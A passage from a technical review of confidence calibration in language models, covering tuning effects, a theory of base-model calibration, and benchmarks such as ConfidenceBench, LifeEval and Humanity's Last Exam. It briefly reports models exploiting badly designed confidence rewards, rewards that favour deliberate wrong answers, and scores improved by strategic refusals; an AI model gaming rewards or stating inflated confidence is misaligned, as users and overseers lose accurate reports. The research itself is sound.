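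The paper describes these errors as covering all four options, but they seem to cover only the option each model chose. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.38 on the plain prompt, but an average over all four options couldn't exceed 0.36 for a model that is right 57% of the time.

### Stronger effects and exceptions

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a much larger effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. In seven pairs of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 before tuning and between 0.33 and 0.66 afterwards. Accuracy rose slightly in three pairs and fell slightly in four. If a model is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the tuned Gemma 3 4B and 27B had similar mean confidence, about 94% and 96%, although the 4B model was right 30% of the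 time and the 27B model 48%.

The paper calls this cost an apparently inherent side effect of current tuning methods. That goes too far, because two of the same pairs changed in the opposite direction on another task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on 500 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, which the models had to sort by purpose. Tuning worsened calibration in five of eight pairs and improved it in three:

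| Model | Test | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Sorting requests | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sorting requests | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The scoring method may explain much of the difference. On the sorting task, confidence came from the probability of a label that the model wrote out in full. A base model may spread its probability over many other continuations, whereas a tuned model has learned to reply with the label. If so, tuning improved calibration by teaching the format. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) similarly found that tuning worsened many measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions but seemed to improve some on open-ended ones.

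The harm is therefore well established for letter probabilities on exam questions, and much less so for other tasks and scoring methods.

### Confidence in the model's own answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the same six pairs for their confidence directly. They went through the four options of each question in turn and asked how likely each was to be correct. The average ECEs over the six pairs, with the letter probabilities for comparison, were:

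| Method | Base | Tuned | Tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True), every option | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage, every option | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal label, every option | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The tuned model was worse than its base model in all 18 combinations of model and method that asked directly, with or without the template.

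The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own rather than the user's, and this made them worse calibrated. ECE rose by an average of 10 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 26 with verbal labels. The increase varied a lot between models. With stated percentages, it was 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2's ECE rose by 8 to 11 points.

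A tendency to flatter users can't explain this, because it would make models more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident. On MMLU, however, the models hadn't chosen most of these answers, because the researchers inserted each option into the model's turn, including the three wrong ones. Their experiment on school maths is a better test of real use, because the models generated the answers. The ECE still rose by 8 to 14 points on average.

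As a simple remedy, they propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. They report that this makes tuned models almost as well calibrated as base models, and sometimes better. If the table's runs with a template are the ones with the answer in the model's turn, the tuned models' average ECE would fall to about 0.43 for stated percentages and 0.24 for verbal labels, compared with 0.39 and 0.34 for base models. For P(True) it would fall only to 0.19, about twice the base models' 0.10.

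### Why base models might be calibrated

Developers don't train base models to be calibrated, so the models' good calibration results need explaining. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory for confidence measured by sampling, as the share of replies with the most common meaning.

Suppose that on a group of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on replies with one meaning, such as "Paris", and this meaning is right 60% of the time. Training penalises the model by log loss on the real text. The part of the loss that depends on the split between the favoured meaning and all others is

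−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. The model would improve without learning any new facts, just by shifting probability from "Paris" replies to the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove a version for models that are only nearly calibrated.

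The next step is to assume that training on a huge body of text leaves no easy improvements unused, so if the correction is easy to learn, the model will have made it already. This doesn't require the model to be the best possible one. An earlier theorem about slightly larger networks gives the assumption some support but does not prove it for language models.

It remains to say when the correction is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make a "Paris" reply less likely it has to change the probability of the very first token. Let g(t) be the chance that the reply will end up meaning "Paris" if the next token is t. In the example, the corrected probability of t is proportional to

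old probability of t × [g(t) × 0.6/0.7 + (1 − g(t)) × 0.4/0.3]

If the token is "Paris", g is 1 and the probability is multiplied by 0.86. If it is "Lyon", g is 0 and the factor is 1.33. If it is "It", which could lead to any answer, g may be about 0.7, so the factor is 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to a model that already has g could carry out this calculation. The proof shows that a network can represent the correction, but not that training will produce it.

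This reasoning leads to the conjecture that a base model should be calibrated on questions like those in its training text if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates one. It doesn't need to be able to identify the correct answer.

### Three predictions and their results

The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after preference training or other reinforcement learning, because these methods don't minimise log loss. It also gives no reason to expect it when a model reasons before answering, because the model usually can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done.

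Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, hard factual questions, school maths problems and harder maths problems. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and they sampled 50 replies per question.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration had no visible relationship with accuracy.

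Many tuned models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. The base model Mistral 7B could be compared with two tuned versions of itself. One had supervised fine-tuning, and the other then had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two, as the theory would suggest, since supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, as pre-training does.

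Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on maths. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if 60% of the samples give the right answer on every question, the model's accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 60%. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on the harder problems.

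These predictions weren't new, as Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge, and they could also follow from other theories. A more specific test measured how well Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes could learn to predict their own distribution of answers to school maths problems from the question alone. The models were better calibrated where this was easy to learn. The test needs no answer key, so an analyst could use it to identify likely miscalibration before any outcomes are available, although the evidence so far comes from one model family and one dataset.

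### What in the tuning does the damage

The evidence on supervised fine-tuning conflicts. Zhu and colleagues found that it harmed calibration, but the supervised version of Mistral 7B was still fairly well calibrated. The results may differ partly because the first test used token probabilities and the second used sampled meanings. Overfitting could explain the rest of the difference. Log loss rewards calibration on the examples a model trains on, but after several passes through a small dataset the model can become too sure of those examples and do worse on new text. This would fit the finding that the harm grew with each pass and was greatest for a narrow dataset.

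*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that label smoothing lowered calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with very little loss of accuracy. Label smoothing trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty about each next token, so this result is further evidence that the fine-tuning target matters.

One way preference training can add overconfidence is through the reward model it usually relies on, a second model that scores replies by how much people would prefer them. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a random confidence from 0 to 10 to replies and compared the rewards. When two replies were identical except for the number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with high confidence, even if people had rejected that reply.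 Training against such a reward teaches a model to state high confidence whether or not it is right.

Preference training can also concentrate probability on one answer. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward for the first is higher by 2β. The odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, and its probability from 0.6 to 0.92, without any new evidence that it is right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls the extreme form "preference collapse" and argues that it carries over from conversation to multiple-choice questions, where models favor one option to the exclusion of the others.

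Training on problems with a right answer creates a similar incentive. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and admitting ignorance gets none. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks also reward guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

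At least some of the original information seems to survive tuning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in base models' internal activity that corresponds to stated confidence. Adding this pattern to the tuned models changed the confidence they stated in all three model families tested. This shows that the tuned models still represent confidence in a similar way, but not that the confidence they represent is well calibrated. The success of a single temperature in 2022 is better evidence of good calibration.

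### Training for calibration

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the reward. One retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply without its stated confidence. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the reply scores 1 above the average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 below. Neither method needs an answer key.

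On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, adjusting the rewards cut the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.17 with ordinary preference training to 0.05, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. But the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones stayed at 0.58, only slightly better than chance, so the model stated lower confidence overall with little improvement in matching it to individual answers. On maths problems that it had to answer without written working, it was right about 10% of the time and its ECE was still 0.80.

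The same results complicate the claim that ordinary preference training worsens stated confidence. For Llama 3 8B on three of the datasets, preference training lowered the ECE in five of six settings. On the maths problems with reasoning, the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Adding accuracy and ECE gives a mean confidence of about 98% before the training and over 99% afterwards, so the ECE fell only because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%.

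A newer approach rewards calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, in which a model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The best confidence is therefore q = p, and the reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. With an answer that has a 60% chance, an honest model earns 0.36 on average. With one that has a 30% chance, it earns 0.09.

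Some proper scoring rules don't work here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that using log loss as the penalty can reward deliberate mistakes. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The Brier penalty avoids this at its normal weight, but doubling it would bring the problem back for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

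Other recent methods vary the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the model with a form of the Brier score, so that it puts its probability on the written confidence closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) asks for a confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. The Qwen3-8B experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues showed that a lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean a model has become better at recognising its mistakes.

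### Base models on exam questions and on census records

Base models are calibrated on exam questions, but on census records they give nearly everyone a score close to 0.5. The theory suggests one explanation. The web contains many exam questions followed by their answers, so a model can lower its training loss by adjusting its confidence on such questions. Lists of census features followed by a letter for the person's income are rare, so training does little to make those probabilities accurate.

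The lack of solved examples may also matter. Nakkiran and colleagues put five in every prompt, while Cruz and colleagues used none. Kadavath and colleagues found that without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than ranking. This closely resembles the census results, where base models ranked people well but gave them all similar scores. The lack of examples can't be the full explanation, because the base models in the six pairs tested on MMLU were well calibrated without them.

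Averaging over both orders of the options could also contribute, because it turns a strong preference for one letter into a score near 0.5.

An analyst could test these explanations by running base models on the census tasks with and without solved examples, which Folktexts can already add, and keeping the scores for each option order separate. If the examples make the scores spread out to match the observed frequencies, unfamiliarity with the task was the main problem. If the scores stay bunched in each order, the models probably can't turn their information about incomes into probabilities without further training.

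### When stating a probability helps

Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. The census results mostly support this, since asking for a number lowered the ECE in 38 of 45 combinations of tuned model and task. On MMLU, however, tuned models were still worse calibrated than base models when they stated a percentage, and their ECE was 0.61, compared with 0.22 for letter probabilities.

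Part of this conflict comes from treating different comparisons as the same. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of getting a confidence from the same tuned model. A stated percentage can be the better of the two and still be less well calibrated than a base model's confidence.

The gap between 0.61 and 0.22 probably comes from asking about every option. Suppose a tuned model states 80% for any answer it is shown, and its own choice is right 73% of the time, the average for the six tuned models with templates. Its stated confidence in its own choices is off by seven points. But only one option in four is correct, so its stated confidence across all the options is off by 55 points. The real models behaved similarly, stating confidences for the four options that added up to as much as 315%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report stated percentages for the chosen option alone, so this explanation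 is untested.

It would also fit the census results, because a prompt for the chance of a high income includes no proposed answer for the model to endorse. The risk is greater when a doctor asks a tuned model about four possible diagnoses one at a time, because the model may give high confidence to all four.

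## Comparing commercial models by the confidence they state

Many commercial models return only text, so a comparison across companies usually has to rely on the confidence the models state. The analyst asks each model questions with known answers and has it state, as a percentage, how likely each of its answers is to be right. The analyst then marks the answers and scores the percentages like any other probabilities.

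### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used this method to test 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest of them from early 2026. The lead author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the team keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 questions of each kind:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table
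- calculations in which a small rounding error leads to a wrong option
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

The prompt requires a letter and a confidence given as a whole number from 0 to 100. It defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times, and one human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question. In the table, the "constant" column is the Brier score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

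| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
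| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
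| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. They give first place to Claude Opus 4.6 because its Brier score is slightly lower before rounding. That difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the two models are really tied. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini only tied despite getting more answers right, so its confidence must have been worse. The smooth ECE points the same way, at 0.115 for Gemini and 0.059 for Claude. The ordinary ECEs at the top of the table are too close to rank, because the noise floor for 200 evenly spread scores is about 0.07.

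Five of the 15 models did worse than a baseline of 0.1875. This is the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%:

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Whether a model scores worse than random guessing is a poor test of its calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The constant column is a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat their own constants, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to theirs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Flash-Lite's users would be better off ignoring its percentages and assuming that every answer has a 55% chance of being right.

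How refusals are scored also affects the ranking. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and most refusals across the models were to word-lookup questions, often on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which gives an average penalty of 0.1875. A model that stated 90% confidence on these questions and was right 56% of the time, like the volunteer, would have an average penalty of 0.36. A model can therefore improve its score by refusing questions it would answer overconfidently.

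### LifeEval

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analyses before testing 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence in their preferred answers averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. Weighting each set by its number of questions lowers these figures to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine percentage points.

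The averages across the 11 models differed greatly between sets:

| Question set | Task | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage | 173 | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% |
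| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |

Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered in a readable form, which removed 144 of the 230 logic puzzles. The HaluEval prompt tells the model that the supplied answer is its own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this kind of framing raises confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96% in these answers, but 52% were correct.

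LifeEval is a new test that varies the difficulty of its questions without changing their subject. In a typical question, the model has to guess the age at death of an American man who lived to at least 25, and state how confident it is that the guess is within five years. Other versions change the sex, the age already reached or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

US life tables give the true chance that each guess falls within the margin. If a model guesses 78 with a margin of five years, the chance is

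Σ P(alive at age i, given alive at 25) × P(dying at age i, given alive at i), for i from 73 to 83

Because this chance is known, the researchers can check the confidence in a single answer without grouping it with others. They had originally planned to mark each guess as right or wrong instead.

Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time, and most models came within four points of that. Their confidence was much further off. With a margin of one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Between the hardest and easiest questions, the true chance rose by 82 points but the stated confidence rose by only 46.

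The models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models did much better on this test. Their mean confidence was 53.5%, close to the 54.2% chance that their guesses were right. The chat models had a mean confidence of 66.5%, but their guesses had a 52.8% chance of being right. The reasoning models also had a lower average ECE (0.04, compared with 0.15) and a higher correlation between stated confidence and true chance (0.94, compared with 0.48). Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, barely lowered its confidence as the questions got harder.

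The evidence that reasoning caused the improvement is weaker. The life tables are public, and a language model used as a judge found clear use of specific table values in half of the responses from OpenAI's o3 and about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost no such use in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, yet both models were well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06. But these two models may not have reasoned at length. They solved fewer than half of the logic puzzles, while the other three reasoning models solved at least 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was classed as a chat model, also solved at least 95%. The reasoning and chat models also differ in size and age.

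### How difficulty changes the ranking

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% for every answer. It would be overconfident by 40 percentage points on a hard test where it gets 50% right, and underconfident by seven points on an easy test where it gets 97% right.

The data from Michael and colleagues include a reversal of this kind:

| Model | Test | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
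| OpenAI o3 | Science questions | 83% | 98% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Science questions | 95% | 91% | 0.05 |
| OpenAI o3 | Logic puzzles | 82% | 97% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logic puzzles | 89% | 34% | 0.57 |

On the science questions, the small Llama model looks much better calibrated than o3. But on the logic puzzles, the Llama model's accuracy was 57 points lower, while its confidence was only six points lower. The easy science questions alone didn't show that its confidence changed little with difficulty.

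Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. Anyone whose confidence behaves like this will be overconfident on a hard enough test and underconfident on an easy enough one. A finding that models are overconfident by nine points therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose.

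### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, according to the UK government's guide to *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists a calibration error beside the accuracy of nearly every model.

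The published error is the square root of the Brier score's reliability term, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, whereas the usual ECE averages their absolute sizes. It is never lower than the ECE for the same bins, and is higher when the size of the gap differs between bins. The ECE is never lower than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so adding the published error to the accuracy gives an upper limit on the model's mean confidence.

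The table shows some results from the current leaderboard, whose latest notice is dated 17 September 2026. The February and May versions of the Wikipedia article on the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, show which score belongs to each named model.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked model | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second-ranked model | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
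| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The first-ranked model has about half the calibration error of Nova Pro, but this could be entirely because it gets more answers right, since both could have stated about 84% confidence on average. The second-ranked model has practically the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same questions, but a calibration error of 20 instead of 51. Comparing models of similar accuracy removes most of the effect of difficulty, so this difference must come from the confidence they state.

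*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) reported that these two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. The leaderboard doesn't show steady progress since then. Three of the models with an accuracy above 40% have errors of at least 50.

The choice of questions also raises the calibration errors. Contributors could submit a question for human review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If the exam keeps only the 100 it got wrong, the model appears 90% confident and never right. The effect is strongest for the models used as filters and any that make the same mistakes. Scale Labs describes the original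 results, with calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%, as strong evidence of confabulation. The results show that the models were overconfident on these questions, but not that they are equally overconfident on ordinary ones.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look more overconfident. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

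The result depends heavily on the questions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a calibration error of 46 on this exam, where its accuracy is 34%, but an ECE of only 0.07 on ConfidenceBench. The two measures differ, but not by nearly enough to explain this gap. The model's mean confidence may have been similar on both tests, since it was between 69% and 76% on ConfidenceBench and at most about 80% on the exam.

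The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that includes miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam as one of six tests of high-risk behaviour. A model can therefore appear safer on this part of the index just by answering more questions correctly. The exam's maintainers also publish a version that they keep updating, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones. A model whose confidence stays the same will probably have a higher calibration error on the updated version.

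### Confidence priors in reasoning models

A reasoning model may state high confidence whatever the question. Wang and colleagues use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence values that a model states before any training to improve them. They measured it in three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, by sampling ten responses to each of a large set of maths problems. Most of the stated confidences were one of a few high values, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. Wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

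Qwen3-8B was also less well calibrated on harder questions. Its ECE was 0.34 on eight maths benchmarks, where its accuracy was 59%, and 0.47 on eight other reasoning benchmarks, where its accuracy was 45%. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 94% on the first group and 92% on the second, so the higher calibration error on the second group would come almost entirely from lower accuracy.

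These results seem to conflict with the good calibration of the reasoning models on LifeEval. One possible reason is that the margin in a LifeEval question indicates its difficulty, since a one-year margin is harder than a 20-year margin. On a maths problem, a model has to detect possible errors in its own solution. Another possible reason is that the models tested by Wang and colleagues were much smaller.

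Wang and colleagues prove that a narrow prior slows later training. The update for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it, so a value that appears once in 1,000 responses has almost no influence. To widen the prior, they first trained the model on its own responses with new confidence values attached. They sampled 50 responses per question and set the new confidence to

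target = 0.5 × share of the 50 that were correct + 0.5 × (1 if this response was correct, otherwise 0)

If 30 of the 50 were correct, the right answers got a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30. The training data contained equal numbers of responses for each target value. Adding this step before RLCR, which rewards both accuracy and calibration, lowered the final ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on the other benchmarks. On maths, it also raised the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones, from 0.82 to 0.86. This suggests that the model had information about its mistakes that its usual confidence values didn't reflect.

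A comparison of stated confidence should include results from tests of different difficulty and a histogram of the stated values. The histogram shows how little evidence a test provides about low confidence values. If fewer than 5% of the values are below 0.5, a test with 200 questions has fewer than ten answers for checking calibration in that range.

### What developers publish

In a May 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine model reports from seven developers, including those for open models such as DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. OpenAI published calibration results for GPT-4 in 2023, but its later reports in the review have none. The review predates the system cards for later models, which may report calibration. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam lists an accuracy but no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its newest entries.

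Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that leaderboards add a column for it. They also want paper reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. For most benchmarks this would take little extra work, because the answers are already marked and the only other requirement is a confidence for each one. A developer that runs Humanity's Last Exam with the standard prompt already has the marks and the confidences.

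Such comparisons are also fairly inexpensive. Michael and colleagues estimate that they spent about $565 in total on requests to nine hosted models, each answering about 7,500 questions.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose instead changing the marking so that a confident wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model then gains from answering only if its chance of being right is above 75%. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, but this only tests whether it answers when its chance of being right is above a single threshold and says "I don't know" when it is below.

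### Prompts without a standard and text without one right answer

A calibration column on a leaderboard would be hard to interpret without a standard prompt. ConfidenceBench asks for the probability that the chosen answer is correct and explains what a confidence of 25 means. Michael and colleagues ask for a probability for every option on their multiple-choice questions, and Humanity's Last Exam asks for a "confidence score". ConfidenceBench also scores refusals, while Michael and colleagues drop them. Because wording alone can shift stated confidence, the results of these tests aren't directly comparable. Leaderboards could avoid part of this problem by giving every model the same published prompt, although one wording may suit some models better than others.

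A column showing only the ECE would also reward developers for training a model to state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so the column would need the Brier score or AUC beside it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that stated confidence combines two abilities, recognising uncertainty and expressing it accurately. A poor score doesn't show which one the model lacks. Someone who relies on the stated number has the same problem either way, but a developer trying to fix it would need to know which ability is lacking.

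Open-ended writing is harder to test, because many different texts can be good answers and none may be entirely right or wrong. If a model writes a medical summary containing 20 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A stated confidence of 95% would be right for each claim but far too high for the whole summary, so the analyst has to specify what the percentage refers to before asking for it.

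Marking whole texts has a similar difficulty. An analyst can count a summary as correct if a reviewer gives it at least eight out of ten, but changing this threshold would change the accuracy and therefore the calibration error. Checking each claim separately avoids the threshold, but it treats a wrong drug dose and a wrong publication year as equally serious and misses anything important the summary leaves out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest grouping responses by meaning as a starting point for defining confidence. That works when repeated answers can agree, as with a diagnosis, but two good essays on the same topic may have little in common. They consider calibration for such writing an open research problem and argue that, in the meantime, developers should start reporting calibration for exam questions, maths and code.

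## Applying a result to a new task, and recalibrating

Published tests rarely use the population and outcome that a particular hospital, lender or employer cares about. Good calibration on one task is only weak evidence of good calibration on another, so anyone who wants to act on a model's scores needs to check them against outcomes from their own task. They can often use the same outcomes to correct the scores.

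### From one table to another

Ren and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024 on 31 tables, using multiple-choice scoring and up to 1,000 rows per table. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, far above the noise floor of about 0.03. The range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.65 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.04 to 0.50 for Llama. Some of the results were:

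| Outcome | AUC, GPT-4o mini | ECE, GPT-4o mini | AUC, Llama | ECE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride in Mexico City | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Journey to work over 20 minutes | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Diabetes, US health survey | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Diabetes, Pima Indians dataset | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Diabetes, lifestyle statistics | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
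| Malignant breast tumour | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

In three of these rows, the task is to predict who has diabetes, yet Llama's ECE is below 0.10 on two of them and 0.50 on the third. GPT-4o mini is better calibrated than Llama on taxi rides but worse on journeys to work. On breast tumours, Llama ranks patients extremely well but is badly miscalibrated.

The tables cover different people and features as well as different outcomes. Even across the five census tasks, which all come from one survey, the ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.42 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.04 to 0.28 for Llama.

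Ranking performance also varied a lot between columns of the same table. Only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's AUC lay between tables, and only 13% for Llama. This is partly because some columns are hard for any model to predict. Dividing each AUC by that of an XGBoost model trained on the same task raised the shares to 53% and 48%. The language models are therefore better at some subjects than others, but this is little help to someone who needs good predictions of one particular column.

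### Scores that are wrong in one direction

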